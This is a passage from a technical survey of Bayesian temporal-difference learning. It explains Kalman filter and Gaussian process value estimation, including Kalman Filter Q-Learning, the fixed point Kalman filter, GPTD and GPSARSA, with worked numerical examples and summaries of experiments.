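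They call the choice of W an open question and in some of their experiments use W = ηP, where η is a small positive constant. This multiplies the covariance matrix P by 1 + η at every step, which discounts old observations exponentially. With η = 0.01, an observation counts half as much after 70 steps. For a single weight that the agent measures directly at every step, the gain settles at η/(1 + η), or about 0.01, whatever the prior and the noise variance. Choosing η therefore sets the constant learning rate that the filter ends up with.

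As a side effect, the rule also inflates the variances of weights that the agent's current experience does not involve. These variances grow by 1% a step, so after 1,000 steps they are about 21,000 times as large. With a fixed W, they would grow only linearly.

Geist and Pietquin tested how well these methods track a changing value function on the Boyan chain, a standard problem with 13 states. From most states the agent moves one or two states towards the end with equal probability, for a reward of −3. The last move gives −2. Four features represent the true values exactly. They multiplied every reward by ten from the 70th of 140 episodes onward, and averaged the results over 300 trials. The Kalman filters with η = 0.01 followed the change, but GPTD and least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), which fits the weights to all past transitions with equal emphasis, did not. The basic filter's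 estimates were biased throughout because the transitions are random.

The result shows that forgetting helps after a change, but not that forgetting requires a Kalman filter. Geist and Pietquin acknowledge that LSTD or GPTD could include a forgetting factor, although they find forgetting more natural in their own framework. With W = 0 and linear features, their filter is the same algorithm as GPTD with a fixed set of features. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019) points out that random walks describe slow drift better than sudden change.

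### Measuring the bootstrapped target instead

A different filter uses the bootstrapped target r + γV̂(s′) as its measurement and φ(s) as its measurement vector, so a transition can change the posterior only for the value of s and the values of states that share features with s.

Tripp and Shachter (2013), in *Approximate Kalman Filter Q-Learning for Continuous State-Space MDPs*, apply this design to action values. Each pair of a state and an action has a feature vector φ(s,a), and Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ. After a transition, Kalman Filter Q-Learning works as follows:

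1. Compute the target ν = r + γ max φ(s′,b)ᵀm, where the maximum is over the actions b in s′. (This takes the maximum of the means in place of the expected maximum.)
2. Choose a variance ε for the target, which Tripp and Shachter call the sensor noise.
3. Compute the gain G = Pφ/(φᵀPφ + ε), with φ = φ(s,a).
4. Add G(ν − φᵀm) to the mean, and subtract GφᵀP from the covariance.

The sensor noise must account for three sources of error: the features may be unable to fit the true values, the observed next state is only one of those that could have occurred, and the agent is unsure of that state's value. A constant ε₀ represents the first two. For the third, Tripp and Shachter add γ² times a variance taken from the actions in s′, and they compare four ways of choosing that variance.

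Suppose s′ has two actions with estimated values 5 and 4 and standard deviations 0.1 and 3, and γ is 0.9. The rules then give very different amounts of noise:

| Rule | Variance it uses | Added to ε₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | That of the action with the highest mean | 0.008 |
| Average | The plain average over actions | 3.65 |
| Max | The largest | 7.29 |
| Boltzmann | An average with Boltzmann weights (here T = 1) | 1.97 |

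In their Cart-Pole experiment the choice had only a small effect, with the average and policy rules somewhat ahead.

On the two-state chain with ε₀ = 0.1, the first target for A is 0 and its sensor noise is 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91. The variance of A falls to 0.476, as it did when the reward was the measurement, but the variance of B stays at 1 and the two values remain uncorrelated. The reward at B then raises B's estimate to 0.909 and leaves A's at 0. On the second pass, A's target is 0.818 and its estimate rises to 0.600.

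This filter never creates correlations between weights when each state has one feature, because each measurement involves a single weight. Correlations appear only when a state has several nonzero features, and they describe how the weights of those features can trade off against each other. They do not capture the dependence of A's value on B's value. Tripp and Shachter list this among their approximations: the method ignores any correlation between the target and the prediction, although both depend on the same uncertain weights.

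### The diagonal filter and its experiments

Approximate Kalman Filter Q-Learning keeps only the variances of the weights. For each weight i, with variance Pᵢ, the gain is

Gᵢ = Pᵢφᵢ/(Σ φⱼ²Pⱼ + ε),

and the new variance is (1 − Gᵢφᵢ)Pᵢ. The cost of an update falls from p² to p. With 128 features, for example, the agent stores 128 variances in place of a matrix with 16,384 entries.

Tripp and Shachter compared both filters with projected TD, their name for Q-learning with linear features and one learning rate for all weights. They ran each algorithm offline, periodically froze its policy and measured the policy's performance. Actions during learning came from Boltzmann exploration, so the variances affected the updates but not the choice of actions. The curves average 32 to 50 runs.

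In the Cart-Pole task, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. Ten times a second, it applies a force of −5, 0 or 5 newtons, and a random force of up to 2 newtons disturbs each push. The 75 features come from a 5 × 5 grid over the pole's angle and angular velocity, repeated for each of the three actions. Each step earns an undiscounted reward of 1, and a test ends after 72,000 steps, or two hours of simulated balancing. The full filter was 100 to 5,000 times as efficient as projected TD, measured by the number of states visited during learning.

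Cashier's Nightmare has 100 queues holding 200 jobs, which gives about 1.39 × 10⁸¹ possible states. At each step the agent serves one queue, and the job at its head moves to a random queue. Every waiting job carries a penalty that depends on its queue. The 100 features are the expected queue lengths after the action. The full filter was numerically unstable, while the diagonal filter did much better than projected TD.

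In **Car-Hill**, an underpowered car has to build up energy to climb a hill. It earns 1 for arriving at the top at a moderate speed and −1 for going too fast or too far in the wrong direction. An 8 × 8 grid for each of the two actions gives 128 features, and the discount factor is 0.999. The full filter was again unstable, and the diagonal filter again did much better than projected TD.

Per update, the full filter performed better early in learning, but the diagonal filter overtook it in the long run, by a large margin in two of the three experiments. Tripp and Shachter say they do not fully understand why. They suspect that the full filter overfits, and they attribute its instability to variances that are too small, which make the policy change slowly. Raising ε₀ reduced the problem somewhat but did not always remove it. They also describe the diagonal update as a compromise between least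 squares and TD's gradient steps that avoids the numerical problems caused by dependencies between features.

A small calculation supports the explanation about variances. Suppose a state has two features, both equal to 0.5, with independent weights of variance 1, and the sensor noise has variance 0.1. One measurement of the state's value reduces each weight's variance to 0.583 and makes the weights negatively correlated, since a higher value of one now requires a lower value of the other. The full filter includes this correlation and computes a variance of 0.083 for the state's value. The diagonal filter ignores it and computes 0.292, so it keeps a larger gain for the states it has visited. If k features are equally active, the diagonal filter's variance for the value is about k times that of the full filter. In the Cashier's Nightmare, nearly all 100 features can be active at once, so the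 difference could be large. The experiments did not isolate this effect, but it would explain why the diagonal filter performed better with targets that the agent keeps revising.

These results do not contradict the two-state chain example. When the reward is the measurement, the correlations carry information from one state to the next, and deleting them leaves A's estimated value at 0. In Kalman Filter Q-Learning they carry no such information, so deleting them loses less. Projected TD's learning rate was chosen from 20 schedules on at least two of the problems, but three simulated tasks with hand-built features are still a narrow basis for ranking the algorithms.

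### The fixed point Kalman filter and its convergence theorem

The Cashier's Nightmare and its features came from Choi and Van Roy (2006), in *A Generalized Kalman Filter for Fixed Point Approximation and Efficient Temporal-Difference Learning*. Their fixed point Kalman filter also uses the bootstrapped target, but its purpose is faster convergence and not a measure of uncertainty. The update is

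θ⁺ = θ + αₜHₜφ(s)(r + γφ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ),

where αₜ is a step size and Hₜ is the inverse of the average of φφᵀ over the states visited so far. With αₜ = 1/t, the weights are the least-squares fit to all past targets, each computed with the weights the agent had at the time. The early targets soon become out of date, and so Choi and Van Roy suggest a step size that decays more slowly, such as a/(a + t) with a large a.

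They prove that the weights converge with probability 1 under these main conditions:

- The step sizes never increase, and their sums meet the same conditions as the learning rates in the Q-learning theorem.
- The states come from a Markov chain that has finitely many states, can reach every state from every other, does not cycle with a fixed period, and starts in its long-run distribution.
- No feature is a weighted sum of the others.
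- The target is correct on average, and its error changes smoothly with the weights.
- The matrix Hₜ settles down fast enough.
- The Bellman operator is a contraction. It brings any two value functions closer together by at least a factor κ < 1, when the distance between them weights each state by how often the agent visits it.

The limit is generally not the best fit to the true values, but its error is at most 1/√(1 − κ²) times the error of the best fit. This factor is 2.3 for κ = 0.9 and 7.1 for κ = 0.99.

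The contraction condition holds for the discounted value of a fixed policy when the agent learns from following that policy. It can fail for the optimality equation, but it holds for optimal stopping, where the agent decides only when to quit and collect a payoff. Choi and Van Roy's first experiment is an optimal stopping problem. The agent holds a fictitious financial contract that pays the current price of a share divided by its price 100 days earlier, and has to decide when to cash it in. With ten features, the filter's policy reached its final payoff almost immediately, well before TD's. The weights kept oscillating, apparently without affecting the decisions.

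They then added an eleventh feature that was pure noise with a mean of 455. TD's weights overflowed unless the step size was very small, and a step size that small made learning much slower. The filter behaved as before, because Hₜ rescales each feature according to its typical size. This is good evidence that the method is robust to badly scaled features.

The theorem does not cover the queueing problem, because the problem's operator is not a contraction in the required sense. The filter still found an optimal policy, while TD did not. Each filter update took 0.0225 seconds, compared with 0.0138 for TD. On a version with ten queues and ten jobs, both methods reached the optimal policy in about the same time. This filter succeeded on nearly the same problem that destabilised the full version of Kalman Filter Q-Learning. One difference is that Choi and Van Roy used a constant step size of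 0.01, so the filter never stopped responding to new targets.

Bertsekas (2011), in *Temporal Difference Methods for General Projected Equations*, classes the fixed point Kalman filter as a rescaled version of TD and notes that it has given favourable results but has not been proved to converge faster. He contrasts it with least-squares policy evaluation, which uses the same matrix but replaces the latest TD error with an average over all the transitions so far, reducing the noise in each step and giving a better theoretical convergence rate. Bertsekas also warns that such methods become unreliable for nonlinear Bellman equations other than optimal stopping.

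### Filters for successor representations

In some models of animal learning, the agent learns which states it will visit separately from the rewards in those states. The successor representation is a table M whose entry M(s,t) is the expected discounted number of visits to state t after starting in s. The value of s is the sum of these entries weighted by the mean reward R(t) in each state, V(s) = Σ M(s,t)R(t). On the two-state chain, M(A,A) = 1 and M(A,B) = 0.9, so V(A) = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the reward at B changes, the agent has to relearn only R(B).

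Geerts and colleagues put a Gaussian belief on the entries of M and update it with Geist and Pietquin's filter. In place of the reward, the measurement is a vector with 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. This vector should equal the row of M for the current state minus γ times the row for the next state.

Geerts and colleagues tested the filter on a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues. Participants first learned two routes: 1 → 3 → 5, which paid $10, and 2 → 4 → 6, which paid $1. They then saw that 3 now led to 6 and 4 to 5, but did not revisit the starting states. State 2 had become the better start, and participants partly revised their preferences to match. Ordinary TD learning of the successor matrix M cannot produce this revision, because it changes only the rows for states 3 and 4. The filter had learned that the rows for 1 and 3 vary together, so the new transition from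 3 also changed the row for 1. It reproduced the partial revision without replaying old experience, which the earlier explanation had required. The filter is therefore a candidate explanation of the behaviour, but replay remains another, and Geerts and colleagues cite evidence for both.

With n states, M has n² entries and their covariance matrix has n⁴, or nearly five billion for a maze with 264 states. The experiment's settings make most of these entries unnecessary. The prior, the drift and the measurement noise all have equal variances and no correlations, so every column of M has the same covariance matrix, with only n² entries. Geerts and colleagues argue that a Gaussian belief can still be a good approximation even though it allows negative numbers of visits, which are impossible.

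*AKF-SR* (Malekzadeh and Salimibeni, 2022) extends the idea beyond tables with radial basis functions, features that are largest at a chosen centre and shrink with distance from it. Malekzadeh and Salimibeni say the filter needs less memory than deep networks and is less sensitive to the choice of settings.

### What fixed features rule out

A linear filter can learn only value functions that are weighted sums of its features. If the only feature in the two-state chain equals 1 in both states, the filter has to give A and B the same value. The best compromise between their true values, 0.9 and 1, is 0.95. A filter that treats rewards as measurements minimises (0.1θ)² + (1 − θ)², which gives 0.990. The fixed point Kalman filter solves a different equation and converges to 0.909. Both answers are algebraically correct, but they divide the unavoidable error between the states differently.

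The variance does not reflect this, because it measures uncertainty about which weights are best, assuming that some set of weights is right. With σ² = 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation of the single weight after 1,000 passes is 0.01. The true value of A is then nine standard deviations from the estimate, and more data will increase that number.

The approach can work well when that assumption holds. *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić, 2026) extends the filter to non-Gaussian beliefs, for instance by passing 1,000 sampled weight vectors through each update. It still uses linear features, and a random walk when the values can change. One test problem is a mass on a damped spring, whose optimal value function is exactly quadratic in position and velocity, so three features are enough. Over 1,000 episodes,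 the filter moved all three weights toward the exact solution faster than TD with a constant learning rate of 0.1. The error in one weight fell close to machine precision after about 600 episodes. That weight also kept the largest posterior variance of the three, so the variances did not rank the errors correctly even in this favourable case.

Adding features reduces the risk of a poor fit, but a regular grid soon becomes impractical. Ten grid points along each of six dimensions make a million features, and a full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries.

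Local features also make the agent overconfident about states they do not cover. Suppose the only feature is a radial basis function, exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its centre, and its weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1. The prior standard deviation of the value is then 1 at the centre but only 0.011 at a distance of 3, where the feature is close to 0. So before visiting either state, the agent is nearly certain that the distant state's value is 0, and a rule that explores where uncertainty is greatest would not send it there.

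## Gaussian process temporal differences: beliefs over whole functions

A filter over local features starts with too little uncertainty about the values of states far from every feature's centre. Gaussian process temporal differences (GPTD) avoids this by putting the prior on the values instead of on feature weights. Conditioning on the observed rewards then gives a posterior for the value of every state, visited or not.

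### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a set of random variables, here one value for each state, such that any finite selection of them has a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel define the process. The mean function, which GPTD sets to zero, gives the expected value of each state before any data. The kernel k(s,t) gives the prior covariance between V(s) and V(t). Even with infinitely many states, as in a maze with continuous positions, the agent needs only the joint distribution of the values of the states it has visited and the state it is evaluating.

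A kernel must be symmetric and positive definite, so no weighted sum of values can have a negative variance. Suppose a designer gives V(A), V(B) and V(C) variance 1 each, and sets the correlation to 0.9 between V(A) and V(B), 0.9 between V(B) and V(C), and 0 between V(A) and V(C). The variance of V(A) − V(B) + V(C) would then be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6, so these beliefs cannot all hold.

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

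k(s,t) = c exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the two states, c is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.88 at half a length scale, 0.61 at one and 0.01 at three. Since k(s,s) = c for every s, the agent begins equally uncertain about all states, however remote.

If the agent could observe noisy values y at the states it visits, it could use ordinary Gaussian process regression. The posterior mean at s would be k(s)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where K holds the covariances among the values at the visited states, k(s) holds their covariances with the value at s, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. But the agent observes rewards, so the model must also relate rewards to values.

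### The matrix H and the posterior

Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, supply it by writing the rearranged Bellman equation once for each step of a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₜ. Stacking the t equations gives

r = HV + N,

where r lists the t rewards, V the t + 1 values and N the noise terms. H has one row for each transition:

```
      1   −γ    0   …    0    0
      0    1   −γ   …    0    0
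H  =  …
      0    0    0   …    1   −γ
```

If the episode ends after sₜ, there is one more equation, r(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + noise. It adds a last row to H whose only nonzero entry is a 1, which makes H square.

The posterior follows in three steps:

1. The rewards are a linear function of Gaussian values plus Gaussian noise, so they are Gaussian too. Their covariance matrix is HKHᵀ + Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise.
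2. The covariance of V(s) with the rewards is k(s)ᵀHᵀ, for any state s.
3. The rule for conditioning one Gaussian quantity on another gives

mean of V(s) = k(s)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹r

variance of V(s) = k(s,s) − k(s)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹Hk(s).

The 2003 model sets the noise covariance Σ to σ²I, which is strictly correct only when transitions are deterministic. The 2005 version uses correlated noise to allow for random transitions.

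The mean has the form k(s)ᵀα, with one weight αᵢ for each visited state that depends on the rewards. The estimated value function is therefore a weighted sum of kernels centred on the visited states, so nobody has to choose the centres in advance.

The two-state chain shows what the kernel adds. Let A and B have the same priors as before, with variance 1 and no correlation, and let σ² be 0.1. Add a third state C that the agent never visits, also with variance 1, whose value has a prior correlation of 0.6 with that of B and none with that of A. For one complete pass,

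H = [1, −0.9; 0, 1], HKHᵀ + Σ = [1.91, −0.9; −0.9, 1.1] and r = (0, 1),

with semicolons separating the rows. The weights come out as α = (0.697, 0.852). These are also the posterior means of A and B, and they match the Kalman filter's figures. For C, k(s) is (0, 0.6), so its mean is 0.6 × 0.852 = 0.511.

| | Mean of C | Variance of C |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 |
| After A → B, reward 0 | 0 | 0.847 |
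| After B → end, reward 1 | 0.511 | 0.671 |

A table or a filter with one feature per state would have left the value of C with mean 0 and variance 1. The kernel lets the agent generalise, but the correlation of 0.6 is entirely the designer's choice. C does not appear in H, so rewards from the chain cannot be used to check that choice. If the true value of C is −1, the estimate is wrong by 1.8 posterior standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.99, C would have a mean of 0.844 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and the estimate would be wrong by 5.7 standard deviations.

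### What a kernel rules out

The kernel restricts the value function in GPTD, even though GPTD is not limited to a short list of features. A Gaussian kernel assumes that values change smoothly, at a typical rate set by c and ℓ. Engel and colleagues used c = 10 and ℓ = 0.2 for a maze in a unit square. With those settings, the values at two positions 0.05 apart have a prior correlation of 0.97, and their difference has a prior standard deviation of only 0.78.

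This assumption can fail when a thin wall separates the two positions. Suppose the true value is −10 on one side and −40 on the other, where reaching the goal takes a long detour. If the agent learns the first value exactly and has never been on the other side, it predicts −9.7 there with a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts the true value 39 standard deviations from the prediction.

Visiting the other side helps only partly. With one reading of each value and a noise variance of 1, the posterior means are −20.3 and −27.3, because under the model the jump is more likely to come from noise than from the value function. Without noise, the mean passes through both readings, but it bends so sharply that it overshoots. At a point 0.1 further from the wall on the better side, it predicts a value of +41, which is impossible in a maze where every step gives a reward of −1. More data nearby would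 correct these errors, but the agent needs many more visits near a wall than in open space.

A polynomial kernel, k(s,t) = (1 + sᵀt)^p, instead assumes that the value function is a polynomial of degree at most p. It is equivalent to a linear model whose features are all products of the coordinates up to that degree. In two dimensions with p = 2, these are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². The kernel permits large values and steep slopes far from the origin. With p = 2, for example, the prior variance is 1 at the origin and 100 at a distance of 3. The kernel suits a problem like the damped spring, whose value function is exactly quadratic. But it can't represent local detail, and a reading at one place changes the estimates almost everywhere. A polynomial that drops steeply at a wall will therefore bend in places where the true values are flat.

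A kernel for a maze could use distance along the corridors instead of straight-line distance, so that positions on opposite sides of a wall count as far apart. This requires knowing where the walls are beforehand, and the Gaussian formula applied to path lengths does not always give a positive definite kernel.

### The cost and the sparse dictionary

Computing the exact posterior requires inverting a matrix with one row for each step. The inversion time grows with the cube of the number of steps, and the memory required grows with the square. After 20,000 steps, K has 400 million entries. Updating the inverse recursively avoids recomputing it from scratch, but the update at step t still takes on the order of t² operations, so updates become slower as the agent learns.

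Many of those entries are redundant, because a state close to several earlier ones adds little. Engel and colleagues therefore keep a dictionary of m representative states and test each new state s against it:

1. Compute a = K̃⁻¹k̃(s), where K̃ is the kernel matrix of the dictionary states and k̃(s) holds their covariances with s. These are the best coefficients for predicting V(s) from the values of the dictionary states.
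2. Compute δ = k(s,s) − k̃(s)ᵀa, the part of the prior variance that this prediction leaves unexplained.
3. If δ exceeds a threshold ν, add s to the dictionary. Otherwise, leave it out and represent it by the coefficients a.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, a longer manuscript by Engel, Mannor and Meir, explains δ as the variance that V(s) would still have if the agent knew the values of all the dictionary states exactly. With A and B in the dictionary, δ for C is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so a threshold of 0.1 would admit C on its first visit. If the correlation between B and C were 0.96, δ would be 0.078, and the method would instead treat V(C) as 0.96 × V(B).

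Each update now takes on the order of m² operations. Under mild conditions on the kernel and the state space, the dictionary eventually stops growing, and so does the number of operations per step. The test is weak at walls because it uses only the kernel and the states, not the rewards, so it admits no extra states where the value function turns out to be steep.

Once the dictionary stops growing, GPTD becomes a Kalman filter over weights. Let v be the vector of values at the dictionary states, with prior mean 0 and covariance K̃. Every other value is approximately a(s)ᵀv, and so a reward satisfies

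r = (a(s) − γa(s′))ᵀv + noise.

This is the linear measurement from the previous section, with a(s) as the feature vector, v as the weights and no drift. The posterior means are identical if the noise is white. (Correlated noise requires extra hidden variables.)

The filter gives V(s) the variance a(s)ᵀPa(s), and sparse GPTD adds δ for that state. For C, which was never visited, the filter's variance would be 0.36 × 0.085 = 0.031, and adding δ = 0.64 gives the correct 0.671. Adding δ also corrects the variance for the radial basis feature, whose prior standard deviation was 0.011 at a distance of 3. At that distance δ is almost 1, so GPTD keeps nearly all of the prior variance.

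The representative points can also be artificial states. *Sparse Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning for Marine Robot Navigation* (2018) uses a small number of these, called pseudo-inputs, and positions them to make the observed rewards as probable as possible. In one illustration with 50 training samples, seven pseudo-inputs gave a posterior nearly identical to the exact one once their positions had been optimised, but not before. *Recursive Sparse Pseudo-input Gaussian Process SARSA* (Martin and Englot, 2018) derives recursive updates that let the method reuse earlier matrix inverses while the robot is running.

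In *Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes*, Lu and Giannakis (2021) replace representative states with random features. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two states, they draw D random frequencies from the kernel's Fourier transform and use a sine and a cosine of the state at each frequency as features. The inner product of two states' features approximates the kernel, and an ordinary Kalman update over the 2D weights replaces the growing matrix. The features are not local, so the prior variance is the same at every state. But because there are only 2D weights, enough data can make the variance too small even at states the agent has never been near. In two simulated tasks, this version was about as accurate as the dictionary method and much faster.

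### Fitting the kernel to data

The usual way to set c, ℓ and σ² is to choose the values that make the observed rewards most probable. Under the model, the rewards have a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance S = HKHᵀ + Σ, so their log probability is

−½ rᵀS⁻¹r − ½ log det S + constant.

The first term penalises kernels that make the observed rewards surprising, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to make almost any rewards plausible. For one pass through the chain with σ² fixed at 0.1, the best common prior variance for A and B is about 0.6 instead of 1.

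Jung and Stone apply this method to GPTD in *Feature Selection for Value Function Approximation Using Bayesian Model Selection*. With more elaborate kernels, the fit can identify state variables that do not affect the value. Removing them improved predictions and reduced computation. The simplest such kernel has a separate length scale for each variable, and a very long one means that the variable hardly matters. But the fit could not have found the correlation of 0.6 between B and C, because C was unvisited. A Gaussian kernel avoids this problem by applying one length scale to the whole state space, so the agent can estimate the length scale where it has data and use it elsewhere. This works only if the values vary at a similar rate in both places.

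Reisinger, Stone and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Online Kernel Selection for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, found that the choice of prior strongly affects the agent's performance. Their method replaces kernels while the agent learns. On several tasks and for many kernel families, it eventually performed significantly better than standard GPTD and tile coding, which builds features from overlapping grids.

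Lu and Giannakis run several kernels in parallel instead. Each kernel has its own posterior, and Bayes' rule scales each kernel's weight by the probability it assigned to the latest reward. Suppose two kernels have equal weight and both predict the next reward with a variance of 0.04, one with a mean of −1.1 and the other with a mean of −0.5. If the reward is −1, the first kernel's weight rises to 0.95. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the kernels' means. Its variance includes the spread of those means, so the agent is less certain when they differ.

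The ensemble had Gaussian kernels with length scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. One task was a ring of 50 states with ten random coordinates each, where the agent always moves to the next state. The other was Puddle World, a unit square in which the agent moves north or east at random and is penalized more for stepping in puddles. The ensemble's errors, averaged over 100 trajectories, were lower than those of either single-kernel method. Both single-kernel methods used a preselected length scale, 0.1 on the ring and 1 in Puddle World, so the tests mainly show the benefit of not having to choose one in advance. The weights are also the same for every state, so the ensemble cannot use a short length scale near a wall and a long one elsewhere.

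Lu and Giannakis also bound the errors of the single-kernel version without assuming that its model is right, though neither of their two bounds is a strong guarantee in practice. The first compares the method's cumulative squared Bellman error over T steps with that of the best fixed function in hindsight, and they say that the excess grows only as log T. That rate requires the error in approximating the kernel to shrink as T grows, which by the theorem's formula takes on the order of T² random features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of features also multiplies the logarithm in the bound. With a fixed number of features, the bound contains a term proportional to T. The second theorem limits the average squared error in predicting returns to 2(1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)² times that of the best fixed function, which is a factor of 98 for γ = 0.75.

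### GPSARSA: from evaluating a policy to improving it

The 2003 algorithm estimates the values of states under a fixed policy, so the agent needed a model of the environment to choose actions from them. GPSARSA, which Engel and colleagues introduced in 2005, removes this requirement by learning action values. It takes its name from SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the sequence state, action, reward, next state, next action. The model is the same as before, with pairs of states and actions in place of states:

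r = Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) + noise.

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. The equation has no maximum over actions, so it stays linear and the Gaussian formulas still apply. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one, so its policy improves as its estimates do. But GPSARSA does not give less weight to rewards collected under earlier policies.

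The kernel now has to compare pairs, and Engel and colleagues multiply a kernel for states by a kernel for actions:

k((s,a),(t,b)) = kₛ(s,t) × kₐ(a,b).

Multiplying a state kernel by an action kernel makes two action values strongly correlated only if both the states and the actions are similar. Adding the kernels would be simpler, but every action value would then be the sum of a state term and an action term, so the same action would look best in every state.

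With continuous actions, finding the best one can be a difficult search at every step. For an agent that can move in any direction, Engel and colleagues avoid the search by choosing a convenient action kernel. They represent an action by a unit vector u and set

kₐ(u,u′) = (1 + b)/2 + (1 − b)/2 × uᵀu′,

where b is between 0 and 1. The kernel is 1 for identical directions and b for opposite ones. The estimate for a state s is a sum over the dictionary pairs (sᵢ,uᵢ), and the only part that depends on u is proportional to (Σ βᵢuᵢ)ᵀu, with βᵢ = αᵢkₛ(sᵢ,s). The best direction is therefore

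u∗ = Σ βᵢuᵢ, rescaled to length 1.

If one nearby pair points east with β = 2 and another points north with β = 1, the agent moves about 27° north of east. If both weights are negative, it moves the opposite way. Solving a small eigenvalue problem gives the direction whose value is most uncertain. An agent can also explore by acting on values sampled from the posterior, as in *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (2018).

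This convenience limits the action values the model can represent. As a function of direction, the action value is always a constant plus a single cosine, so one direction is best and the opposite direction is worst. Suppose the agent stands at a junction where going east or west is worth −10 and going north or south is worth −30. The best fit to these four values is −20 in every direction, which gives the agent no reason to avoid going north or south.

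### The mazes and the octopus arm

In 2003, Engel and colleagues first demonstrated GPTD on navigation in a two-dimensional continuous space, and noticed that random transitions biased the value estimates. In 2005, they tested GPSARSA on a similar maze in the unit square. The agent moves 0.1 in any direction, with a random error of up to 30° either way. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and if it hits an obstacle, it returns to where it was.

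The agent learned for 200 episodes. Each started at a random position and ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 100 steps. The probability of a random action was 10/(10 + T), where T is the number of successful episodes so far. With ν = 0.1, the dictionary levelled off at 150 to 160 state-action pairs, although the agent may have taken as many as 20,000 steps. For the same action, a single dictionary pair can stand in only for positions within about 0.02 of its own. The dictionary stays small because several neighbours together predict a value much better than one does, and because, under the action kernel, at most three actions at a position determine all the others.

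Engel and colleagues present maps of the values, variances and chosen directions from one run, but give no success rate or comparison with another algorithm for this maze. The maps show that the method can learn a usable policy with continuous states and actions. They also show that the prior fits the problem poorly. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.2, but the estimated values go down to about −60, which is about 19 standard deviations below the mean. The posterior variances are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2. The mismatch did not raise them because they depend on where the agent has been, not on the rewards.

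*Learning to Control an Octopus Arm with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, by Engel, Szabo and Volkinshtein, applies GPTD to a much larger problem, a simulated octopus arm. The arm moves in two dimensions and consists of a row of segments with muscles along and across them. Its state has 88 variables. The agent has to bring the tip, or any part of the arm, into contact with a goal region from a random starting position. A feature grid with ten points per variable would need 10⁸⁸ features, whereas GPTD needs only a kernel and a dictionary of states that the arm reaches.

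The actions were much simpler than the state. The slides for Engel's 2006 talk, *Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning*, list six actions, each a fixed pattern of activation for every muscle, plus variants that rotated the base. The agent therefore did not control the muscles individually. Engel and colleagues took the early results as a sign that GPTD is not limited to problems with few dimensions. That is a reasonable reading, since the number of dimensions affects the amount of computation only through the dictionary, which has to grow if the agent visits a wide range of states in all 88 dimensions. Polani later used the octopus arm to demonstrate a kernel-based least-squares method that uses the training targets to help select its basis functions, which GPTD's dictionary test does not do.

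The method has also been used outside simulated movement. *Control of Gene Regulatory Networks with Noisy Measurements and Uncertain Inputs* (2017) uses GPSARSA to choose interventions in a gene network that the controller observes only through noisy measurements. The kernel compares the controller's probability distributions over the network's state.

### Gaussian process critics

An actor-critic method separates the two jobs that GPSARSA combines. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic estimates the action values that tell the actor how to change them. Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2016), in *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, use GPTD as the critic. (The paper extends conference papers of 2006 and 2007.)

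The actor needs the gradient of the expected return with respect to θ, which is

∫ π(s,a) u(s,a) Q(s,a) ds da.

Here π weights each pair by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The vector u(s,a) is the gradient of the log probability of action a in state s. The integral is linear in Q, so a Gaussian belief about Q implies a Gaussian belief about the gradient. For most kernels the integral has no simple formula. The researchers therefore use the Fisher kernel, u(s,a)ᵀG⁻¹u(t,b), where G is the average of uuᵀ under π, for the part of Q that distinguishes between actions. Then G cancels, and the mean gradient is the sum of αᵢu(sᵢ,aᵢ) over the observed pairs.

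The agent also obtains a covariance for the gradient, which indicates how reliable the next policy change is. In the experiments, the agent learned faster than with conventional Monte Carlo gradients or with a Bayesian method that used only whole trajectories. The kernel is restrictive because it makes the differences between actions a linear function of u, which has only as many entries as the policy has parameters.

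### Gaussian process values in 2025 and 2026

In his 2006 talk, Engel listed open challenges that included how to use value uncertainty, how to select actions in a disciplined way and which noise covariance is best. Research on GPTD continues on a small scale. For example, Arnaoutis and colleagues cite both the original papers and the 2021 ensemble in their work on non-Gaussian filters. Other algorithms use Gaussian processes in place of neural networks, but without GPTD's model of the rewards.

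*Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) is an example. Proximal policy optimisation is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. This version represents the value function with several layers of Gaussian processes and trains it to maximise the probability of the value targets. The method therefore performs regression on targets, whereas GPTD treats both values in the Bellman equation as unknown. Uncertainty affects learning because the algorithm calculates how much better an action was than expected using state values sampled from the posterior, and these samples vary widely in uncertain states.

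*Composable Model-Free RL for Navigation with Input-Affine Systems* (2026) uses Gaussian processes partly because, with a differentiable kernel, the slope of the value function is also Gaussian and comes from the same posterior. The robot's controller needs that slope to determine how the value changes as the robot moves. The implementation stores mean values at a fixed set of states, interpolates between them with a Gaussian kernel, and takes the slope from the posterior mean.

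## Random transitions and the noise assumption

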